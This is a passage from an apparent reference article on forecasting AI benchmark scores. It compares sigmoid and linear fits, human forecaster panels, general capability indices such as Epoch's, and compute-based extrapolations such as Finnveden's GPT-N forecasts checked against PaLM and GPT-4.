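| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% |
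| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |

The series leaves out Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode that scored 45.1%, because sources give different dates for the score. AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* lists it under November 2025, while There's An AI For That lists it under February 2026. The series also has no scores between May and November 2025, so it misses any record set in those months. The last score in the series may not have been a record, since ARC Prize described it only as competitive with earlier leaders.

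The backtest uses cutoffs at the ends of May 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, when the best scores in the series were 8.6%, 37.6% and 77.1%. At each cutoff, it fits a straight line to all earlier scores and fits the sigmoid as a straight line through the logits of those scores. Each forecast is compared with the best score in the series at the end of the forecast month. Misses are in percentage points, with a plus sign where the forecast was too high.

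| Cutoff and lead time | Line | Sigmoid | Result | Line's miss | Sigmoid's miss | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, 3 months | 14.7% | 36.5% | no score | – | – | – |
| May 2025, 6 months | 20.1% | 72.5% | 37.6% | −17.5 | +34.9 | −29.0 |
| May 2025, 12 months | 31.0% | 98.2% | 85.0% | −54.0 | +13.2 | −76.4 |
| Nov. 2025, 3 months | 47.3% | 68.8% | 77.1% | −29.8 | −8.3 | −39.5 |
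| Nov. 2025, 6 months | 58.7% | 86.8% | 85.0% | −26.3 | +1.8 | −47.4 |
| Feb. 2026, 3 months | 87.2% | 91.1% | 85.0% | +2.2 | +6.1 | −7.9 |
| Feb. 2026, 6 months | 104.8% | 97.1% | 90.4% | +14.4 | +6.7 | −13.3 |

Twelve-month results for the two later cutoffs do not exist yet, as they fall in November 2026 and February 2027.

At the first cutoff, the sigmoid's six-month forecast was 35 points too high, while the straight line's was too low by about half as much. One score near the floor, DeepSeek R1's 1.3%, caused the sigmoid's error. Without it, the sigmoid would have forecast 32% for November 2025 instead of 72%, and would have been within 6 points of the result. But removing that score would not have reliably improved the forecasts, because the one for May 2026 would then have been 69%, which is 16 points too low.

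The sigmoid was much better for planning dates than this miss suggests. Its first fit predicted a score of 90% in February 2026, about five months before Claude Opus 5 reached it. The straight line fitted to the same three scores predicted 90% in February 2029.

The sigmoid was most accurate when it started from the middle of the rise, with errors of 8 and 2 points. From the same point, the line was still about 30 points too low because the slow early months made its slope too shallow. By February 2026 the line had caught up and gave the best three-month forecast in the table, but three months later it was above 100%.

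The sigmoid's last two forecasts were too high because progress slowed more than the curve allows. The best score rose by about 0.6 logits a month between November and February, 0.25 from February to April, and 0.17 from April to July. Either a ceiling below 100% or a remainder of unusually hard puzzles would produce this pattern. Fitting the ceiling in February would not have helped, because a least-squares fit to the seven scores then available puts it above 100%. The bias towards low ceilings seems to depend on a recent pause, and there had been none by February.

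Over all six scored forecasts, the average absolute miss was 11.8 points for the sigmoid, 24.0 for the line and 35.6 for "no change". Without the first cutoff, the sigmoid's average falls to 5.7 points and the line's to 18.2.

These averages favour the sigmoid more than they should, because ARC-AGI-2 was already known to have nearly saturated. The six misses also come from only four different results, because GPT-5.5's 85.0% is counted three times. The data are uncertain too. If Gemini 3 Deep Think's 45.1% replaces Claude Opus 4.5's score at the November cutoff, the sigmoid's three-month forecast rises from 69% to 78% and its six-month forecast from 87% to 92%. The next section covers Pimpale and colleagues' tests of date-only fits on more models and benchmarks.

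### Human forecasters on MATH and MMLU

People can take into account things that a curve through past scores leaves out, such as a new training method or a developer's plans. In August 2021, machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

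Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first predictions with the scores of 30 June 2022. On MMLU, the forecasters had predicted 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%. On MATH, they had predicted 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions. The other two forecasts were closer, with scores slightly above the prediction on a video-recognition benchmark and slightly below it on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate interference.

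Predicting no change would have been even worse. The MMLU score was 44% in 2021, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, so repeating it would have missed by about 24 points, compared with 10 for the forecasters. On MATH, the forecasters did only slightly better than a no-change prediction, missing by 38 points instead of 43.

The size of the MATH error also depended on timing. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google model trained further on mathematical text, and its developers published it on the day the question closed. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, gives the record before Minerva as 7%. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 too low. No smooth curve through the earlier scores could have predicted such a jump, though a forecaster could have given it more probability.

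Some of the error may come from weak incentives, since the average payout was only about $20 per question, and from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a forecast distribution could be. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The score reached 50.3% in 2022, which was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

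Forecasts made a year later were better overall. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for the scores in June 2023. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU score, which GPT-4 had raised to 86.4%, fell at his 66th. The crowd forecasts on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, were about as accurate, but the MMLU score again fell far outside the range predicted by Hypermind's forecasters.

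For MATH, Steinhardt used a fitted curve but also listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and more mathematical training data, and estimated what each might add. Most of them did contribute, though he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more general data. This method lets a forecaster check the reasons for a forecast as well as the number. He concedes that two forecasts are too few to show that it works.

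### Later panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the results that later occurred on three benchmarks, and to an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

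| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 resolved questions, including ones about climate and weapons, individual forecasters did not beat either "no change" or a simple extension of the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, with weak evidence that it beat "no change" but none that it beat the trend. This gives some support to mechanical extrapolation, but many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which simple rules do well, so the same rules may not have done best on the four AI questions.

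Forecasts from 421 people surveyed at the start of 2025 were more accurate on benchmark scores. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Miss |
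|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 |

The forecasts had an average absolute error of 10 points, compared with 30 points for a forecast of no change. On RE-Bench, which has a different scale, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13.

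The respondents' written reasons show the same two errors as the fitted curves. On Cybench, some ignored the existing trend and argued from how hard the tasks looked. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to rise quickly towards 90% because the benchmark was on the steep part of its S-curve. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores near 80%, since other estimates put the error rate at 5% to 10% and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's audit found many more defects, but it does not prove that the ceiling was close to 80%, because a problem that some model has solved is solvable even if its tests are unfair.

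Newer forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts have again been too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 forecast will be at least 19 percentage points too low.

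That miss is less dramatic when counted in problems. The set had 15, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out under the article that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. The frontier score of 7% therefore understated what existing models could do, much as the best single run did on FrontierMath.

In April and May 2026, when METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Doubling every seven months, as METR had reported its 50% horizon doing since 2019, would give almost the same figure. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a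 result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

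## Forecasts that pass through a general capability score

A curve fitted to one benchmark uses only that benchmark's scores, and in the first year there may be three or four worth using. A two-step forecast also uses the same models' results on other tests, which are usually numerous. It first predicts a general capability score, a single number for how able a model is across many tasks, and then converts that number into a score on the benchmark.

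### The two steps

In the version that Pimpale and colleagues tested, the first step is a straight line:

z = cx + d

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, and z is the general score. The second step is a sigmoid that turns z into the benchmark score y:

y = 1/(1 + exp(−(ez + f)))

They fit the line only to frontier models. They fit the sigmoid to all models because they expect weak and strong models to follow the same curve.

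Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general score is now 130 and gains 10 points a year, and that models with a general score of 140 get 50% on some benchmark. If each point adds 0.15 logits, the frontier benchmark score is 18% now, 50% in a year and 82% in two years. If the general score instead gains 15 points in the first year, the benchmark score reaches 68%, so a 5-point error in forecasting the general score produces an 18-percentage-point error in the benchmark forecast. At a general score of 160, the same 5-point error would change the benchmark score only from 95% to 98%.

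Substituting the first formula into the second gives 1/(1 + exp(−(ecx + ed + f))), which is again a sigmoid in x. A two-step forecast therefore has the same shape as a one-step sigmoid with its ceiling fixed at 100%, but it uses different data to estimate the steepness and midpoint. A one-step fit estimates both from a few record scores on one benchmark. A two-step fit estimates the pace of progress from the general capability score, which is not close to a floor or a ceiling. It then estimates how benchmark scores vary with capability from every model with a score, including dozens that never set a record. This helps little if all of those models still score near zero, because the midpoint of the second curve is then almost a guess.

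### Where the general score comes from

One candidate for a general capability score is the first principal component of a table of benchmark results, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, calculated it for 77 open models on eight benchmarks. It accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and was close to a general average, since models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A second component gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and a third mainly to programming. Together the three accounted for about 97% of the variation.

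Computing the component requires scores for every model on the same set of benchmarks, and the component stops rising once all of those benchmarks saturate.

Chatbot Arena avoids both problems. Its users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons. Elo has no maximum, and almost every well-known model has a rating. But a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and it measures what users like, which is not always what a benchmark tests. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, Elo and the first principal component shared 74% of their variation.

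The Epoch Capabilities Index is the third kind of general score. The method behind it, which Ho and colleagues published in 2025, estimates a capability C for each model, together with a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. Because strong and weak models overlap on some tests, the method can compare models that never took the same test. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time. It also estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope, which the second step of a forecast uses to convert projected capability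 into a benchmark score.

The scale is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index rescales these scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

All three scores assume that one number can describe a model's capability, which is only roughly true. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability implied, and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Even a perfect forecast of their general score would have given wrong predictions for both benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average, even though it had been fitted to those same scores. They advise checking for such specialisation before using the index to forecast a single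 benchmark, and suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may sometimes work better.

### The backtest on 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict a benchmark score. Two predict it directly from release date or compute. The other four use release date or compute to predict Elo or the principal component, and then predict the score from that. The data came from a public leaderboard of open-weight models with six benchmarks: instruction following, mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning over long stories (MuSR) and a harder version of MMLU (MMLU-Pro). They divided the 38 models into four blocks by release date and used an expanding window, which gave three tests. Each test fitted the methods to all the earlier blocks and scored their predictions on the next one.

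Before testing whole routes, they tested the second step alone, using the curve to predict a later model's benchmark results from its actual general score. To keep the target benchmark's results from influencing the prediction, they excluded that benchmark when calculating the principal component and used only data from before the cutoff. The errors cover all models, not only frontier ones.

| Known about the later model | RMSE |
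|---|---|
| Principal component | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Release date was the worst predictor, as expected in a test that includes small, cheap models. Both general scores predicted better than compute, even after an adjustment that favoured compute. Developers often train a small model on more data than is efficient because it will be cheaper to run, so Pimpale and colleagues converted each model's compute to the smallest amount that should have reached the same loss.

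A forecaster does not know the general score of a future model, so the more relevant test is of the full route. This one counts only errors on frontier models:

| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

For forecasts from release dates, going through the principal component cut the typical error from 12.5 to 8.2 percentage points, and going through Elo cut it to 9.5. For forecasts from compute, the principal component helped a little, but Elo made the results much worse. This may be because the compute figures cover only the first stage of training, while users' preferences depend heavily on later training that shapes how a model answers.

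This failure occurred despite a good fit. On the full data, all four straight lines from date or compute to a general score, including the line from compute to Elo, accounted for more than 91% of the variation among frontier models.

The ranking of the routes is based on very little data. Pimpale and colleagues list release dates for all 38 models, which fall between March 2023 and September 2024, and the three test blocks together cover less than nine months. Some test windows were only two months long, and they say they have little evidence about longer forecasts. The data did not include GPT-4 or Claude, so the "frontier" was that of open-weight models.

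The frontier points can be counted from their list of scores. If the models are split into blocks of 10, 10, 9 and 9, only eight models after the first block set a new record on any benchmark. Those eight set 16 records in total, but none on MuSR, where the best score dates from January 2024.

The simplest baseline, which repeats the best score from before each cutoff, has an RMSE between about 0.07 and 0.11 when calculated for this reference from the same list. The result depends on whether one averages the errors of the separate tests or pools all the misses, and it is approximate because the published scores have only two decimals and the exact block boundaries are an assumption. Even so, the baseline did about as well as the two-step forecasts from dates. Most records in these months were only slightly above the previous one, and a few large jumps account for most of the baseline's error,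 such as Qwen2 72B's 38% on MATH Level 5 when the best score before the cutoff was 7%. The backtest is therefore reasonable evidence that two steps beat one when the forecast starts from a date, but it does not show that either method beats assuming no change.

Some of the scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5 72B has the highest MMLU-Pro score of the 38 models, at 56%, but only 1% on MATH Level 5, where the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B has 19%. Most likely, the scoring program could not parse its answers. Wrong scores like this increase every method's measured error in the all-model test and distort the principal component.

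For their published forecasts for 2026, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which predicts Elo from date and then benchmark scores from Elo. Compute figures are missing for most frontier models, and some also lack the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component. The forecasts were for agents that fix software or break into computer systems, so the researchers also assumed that a method tested on question-answering would work on longer tasks.

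### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan and colleagues asked whether the results of weak models can predict those of much stronger ones. They argue that developers differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into general capability. Within one family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, the first principal component of benchmark scores rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Models from different families could perform very differently with the same compute. Pythia 12B and Phi-2 were trained with about the same number of operations, yet Pythia scored 26% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, while Phi-2 scored 58%. Phi-2 was trained partly on text written by other models, and its compute figure does not include the operations used to generate that text.

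For the main test, they fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the results of the other 30. They used three principal components instead of one. Because they split the models by compute and not by date, some models used for fitting were newer than the ones being predicted. For example, they used Gemma 2B, from February 2024, to help predict the results of Llama 2 70B, from July 2023. The test measures how well a curve extends to stronger models, which is only part of forecasting future results.

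The hardest targets were "emergent" tasks, on which small models score near chance and larger ones seem to improve suddenly. Ruan and colleagues chose four: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. With the default cutoff, many of the weaker models could already do the arithmetic almost perfectly, so they lowered the cutoff for those two tasks to a quarter of the default. They also removed a test of school mathematics from the inputs because scores on it might have revealed the arithmetic results. The general score predicted where scores on each task would rise steeply, with much smaller errors than a curve based on compute.

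This result did not depend on a single cutoff. As the share of models held out fell from 60% to 5%, the three-component score had the lower total error in seven of eight comparisons on emergent tasks. Compute still gave reasonable predictions of a combined score for many reasoning tasks, perhaps because the peculiarities of single tasks averaged out. On a task of writing words in phonetic symbols, the general score gave a reasonable forecast that was better than compute's but did not match the trend exactly, possibly because the input benchmarks do not cover that skill well.

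Ruan and colleagues also tried to predict scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. They held out the top 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, although the held-out models scored more than 10 points above the rest. With so few models, chance could explain much of the success. When they held out the top 20% on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low. They could not test compute as a predictor here because OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed it.

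Their strongest evidence comes from formulas they published in May 2024 and left unchanged. By September they had results for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model at the time. The formulas for the four emergent tasks predicted these results well. A formula for school mathematics problems answered without written reasoning was somewhat off, but still more accurate than one based on compute.

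However, all of these predictions rely on the new model's scores on other tests. For example, the formula for school mathematics with written reasoning takes seven scores and gives the largest weight to MMLU. Llama 2 70B's scores give a forecast of 60%, and an MMLU score 10 points higher would raise it to 72% (both figures calculated for this reference). The method is useful when the target test is expensive and the other seven are cheap. But it cannot predict when a capability will arrive, because someone must first build the model and run those tests.

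Forecasting the general score from compute would remove that requirement, but each developer turns compute into capability at its own rate, which is unknown until it has released several models. Ruan and colleagues found that predictions from compute within one family usually needed at least five models. Even then, for each of the two families they tried, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on another. Forecasting from the release date avoids this problem but requires assuming that the frontier as a whole keeps improving at the same rate.

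### When the pace changes

Ho and colleagues tested that assumption on their own capability scores. They fitted a straight line to the frontier up to the autumn of 2024 (they give the cutoff as September in one place and October in another) and extended it by a year. The forecast was too low. Every model that raised the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose this cutoff because it came just before the shift to reasoning models, so the test shows how the method performs in a bad year rather than a typical one.

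They call the underestimate slight, but a rough calculation made for this report suggests it could have mattered. On their list of notable models, the highest score before the cutoff is 1.81, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. They later estimated that the frontier had been gaining 0.352 units a year until April 2024. At that rate, the top score would have risen from 1.81 to about 2.2 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. The gap is about 40% of the difference between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores. A line fitted to all the data up to September 2024 may have been steeper and missed by less.

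Ho and colleagues' main analysis starts in 2023. When they added the sparse results from 2019 to 2022, the estimated growth over the whole period fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, and the forecast's underestimate grew.

A program that searched for the most likely change of pace placed it in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just below the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set for declaring an acceleration. On simulated data with no change of pace, the program still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If the April date is right, the change began about five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so those models cannot be the whole explanation.

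Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change of pace more thoroughly. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, on four measures of progress. It used an expanding-window backtest and scored each curve mainly on its errors up to six months ahead. On three of the measures (the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index), the most accurate forecasts used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

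A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, but adds that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Progress sped up on the other three measures, which lean towards mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check.

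The two lines did well partly because they were chosen with hindsight. The earliest cutoff for the capabilities index was June 2024, before any developer had released a reasoning model, so nobody could have known then that reasoning models would need a separate line. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

### What the old trend would have predicted for 2026

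In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated from data up to December 2025 that the best score on the published index had grown by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about 8 points a year. Ho and colleagues' slope of 0.352 converts to about the same earlier rate, if the Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed at 130 is the June 2024 version. A forecast that missed the change would therefore fall behind by about 7 points a year.

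The arithmetic below, done for this reference, extends both rates to September 2026, when Epoch AI reported a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Starting point | Rate per year | Forecast | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130) | 8 | 147 | −20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130) | 15 | 163 | −4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150) | 15 | 166 | −1 |

At the old rate, the frontier would have reached 147 in September 2026, but GPT-5 passed that level 13 months earlier. On the invented benchmark from the start of this section, where each point of the capability score adds 0.15 logits, a capability forecast 20 points too low would predict a result of 50% when the actual result is 95%.

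The last two rows are a weaker test than they appear. The rate of 15 points comes from data that include GPT-5 and other 2025 models, so only the months from January to September 2026 were unknown. The straight line predicted scores well over those months. The difficulty was knowing when to abandon the earlier line, since a forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had only a few months of faster growth as evidence.

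A forecaster at the time would also not have had these index values. Each edition estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so new results can change the scores of old models. Epoch AI has listed o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, a trivial difference compared with a 20-point miss. The choice of benchmarks matters more. When Ho and colleagues repeated their fit 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out, the growth rate was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. They published the method only in 2025, so all the values for 2023 and 2024 are reconstructions, based partly on benchmarks that did not exist in April 2024.

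## Forecasts from training compute across many developers

Forecasts based on date fail when the pace of progress changes, as it did in 2024. Training compute might be a more reliable predictor, because developers have to plan and pay for it before a model exists.

### What the method assumes

In its simplest form, a forecast from compute extends a straight line in logits:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b·log₁₀C

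where y is the score and C the training compute. Using a single value of a for all models assumes that two models with equal compute score alike, whoever trained them. Extending the line to future models also assumes that a will stay the same as training methods improve. Neither is true, so what matters is how large the resulting errors are.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both effects on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They corrected each model's MMLU-Pro score for guessing and added terms for the release period and the developer to the formula above. Ten times as much compute raised the score by 0.79 logits, so any other difference in logits can be expressed as an equivalent multiple of compute. The last column of the table, calculated for this reference, applies each multiple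 to a model that would otherwise score 50%.

| Difference | Equivalent factor in compute | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more compute | 10 | 69% |
| Methods of 2024–25 instead of 2022–23 | 7.5 | 67% |
| Most efficient developer instead of a typical small one | 61 | 80% |
| Efficient model instead of an inefficient one from the same developer | 41 | 78% |

The last row compares models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency. Even if a forecaster knew the developer and the period, a forecast of 50% would need a range of about 35% to 65% to cover the middle 80% of models. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and compute, period and developer together left 47% unexplained.

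Shared methods also improved unevenly. Nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain came between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024. The estimate for the third period is slightly lower than for the second. A forecast that added a constant yearly gain to account for better methods would have been too low at first and too high later.

The slope is also uncertain. When Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 logits per tenfold increase in compute in the half with less compute and 0.47 in the other half. A tenfold increase would raise a score of 50% to 75% with the first slope and to 61% with the second. Part of the flattening may be an artefact, because the compute of large closed models is often a rough outside estimate, and random errors in compute make a fitted slope too shallow.

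Compute predicts scores much better at the frontier. The top model in the first period was Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30.2%, and in the last it was GPT-4.5, with 84.6% and nearly 5,000 times more compute. The score rose by 2.5 logits. Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared methods, +0.3 to the change of developer and −1.3 to GPT-4.5's own inefficiency. A forecast from compute alone would have given GPT-4.5 about 89%, only 4 points too high, while one that also allowed for better methods and the change of developer would have given about 95%. But this comparison uses only two models, and the slope was estimated from data that include both. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, although compute remained the main driver of frontier progress when the researchers excluded all models with estimates from that source.

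### A forecast from GPT-3, checked three times

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2023) collected his compute-based forecast from 2020 and two later posts that compared it with new models. The 2020 post, which had the same title, used results from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper for eight models of different sizes. The results covered 11 task categories, including translation, arithmetic, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. In most categories, the model saw a few solved examples before each question.

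Finnveden could not compare the eight models directly by size or compute, because OpenAI had trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text). This was far more text than the small models needed, so they were unusually good for their size, and a curve through the raw results would have risen too slowly. He therefore forecast in two steps, using the loss where other two-step forecasts use a general capability score. He first fitted task scores against the logarithm of the loss, then used the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to calculate the compute needed for a lower loss. Since a scaling law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, a sigmoid in the logarithm of the loss is also a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute.

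This assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later gave this some support. When performance was plotted against compute, three models of different sizes followed separate curves on most tasks, and loss predicted performance better than compute did.

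Finnveden rescaled every score so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. He had to guess the best possible result, and usually put it about 5% above human performance. He fitted straight lines and sigmoids to the scores. He considered the sigmoids the more sensible middle estimate, though he thought they were more likely to be too low than too high. He left one benchmark, ANLI, out of both kinds of fit because its scores had barely begun to rise. Its makers had selected questions that earlier language models got wrong.

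He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. If developers only scaled up the same kind of model, he thought they would more likely than not reach such scores after five to six orders of magnitude. Better software might reduce that by about one order of magnitude.

The first check came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) compared these results with the original sigmoids, fitted only to the GPT-3 models, so it tested a forecast published in advance. PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and matched it on common-sense reasoning and reading. It scored below the curve on general-knowledge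 questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to. Its average over all categories was on trend.

Finnveden put little weight on that average because the categories were combined arbitrarily. He also found the result slightly disappointing. Developers had had two years to improve their methods, so he thought PaLM should have beaten the curve. A reader added that Google had scaled PaLM much as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, so it was no surprise that the model continued the trend. The test therefore provided little evidence about whether the curve would hold for models built differently.

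In May 2023, he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, this time fitting the curves to PaLM as well as the GPT-3 models. He had to rely on leaked figures for PaLM-2's size and training text, and took 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP as fairly safe bounds on its effective compute. On average, PaLM-2 was slightly above the trend if the lower figure was right and slightly below it if the higher one was, so the uncertainty about compute was larger than the forecast error he was trying to measure.

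OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-4 against the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade-school science questions | Above |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | As expected |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Below |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | Below |

ARC here is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, not the ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-4's average was on trend, but Finnveden again suspected that it was slightly below what he should have expected, given better algorithms and fine-tuning. He also called the extrapolation very noisy. The four benchmarks were almost saturated, so any curve that levels off near the maximum would have come fairly close.

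The three checks are encouraging, but Finnveden judged them from graphs and did not calculate an average error. They also tested only short extrapolations. PaLM used about 8 times as much training compute as GPT-3, by the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 is about 8 times PaLM's figure. Each check therefore reached about one order of magnitude beyond the largest model in the fit, or about one and a half for GPT-4 if it used its compute more efficiently than PaLM. The prediction about near-perfect scores reached three to six orders of magnitude beyond the largest model.

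### A new scaling law and the same scores

Between the first and last checks, Finnveden's forecast became more optimistic for a reason unrelated to any benchmark. The law of Kaplan and colleagues implied that developers should spend most of their extra compute on larger models and less of it on more text. In 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Its law for the reducible loss, the part that further training can remove, is

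reducible loss = 406.4·N^(−0.34) + 410.7·D^(−0.28)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the two terms are 0.06 and 0.25, so about four-fifths of its reducible loss came from having too little text. According to the formula, a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with a third of the compute.

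The saving grows with scale. In his 2020 forecast, Finnveden had assumed that text would grow roughly as the 0.74th power of the number of parameters. Suppose a developer used 1,000 times GPT-3's compute in those proportions. The formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.126, which a model with the best proportions would reach with only about 120 times GPT-3's compute. A target that seemed three orders of magnitude away would then be about two away, although no model had taken a new test. (These figures are calculations for this reference, not Finnveden's own.)

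Finnveden could not simply swap one law for the other, because the two research groups had measured loss on different text with different tokens. Instead, he calculated the smallest model and amount of text that would have matched each GPT-3 model's loss under the old law, and entered those into the new one. Compared with entering each model's actual size and amount of text, this changed the result by a factor of about 1.6 in compute for GPT-3 itself and about 4 for the smallest models.

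The old scaling law was a source of uncertainty from the start. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* noted that two formulas in Kaplan and colleagues' paper contradicted each other above about a trillion parameters, and that different constants from that paper would have raised the compute estimates two- to fivefold. A backtest that uses only one scaling law does not account for this kind of error.

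### The best scores at each level of compute

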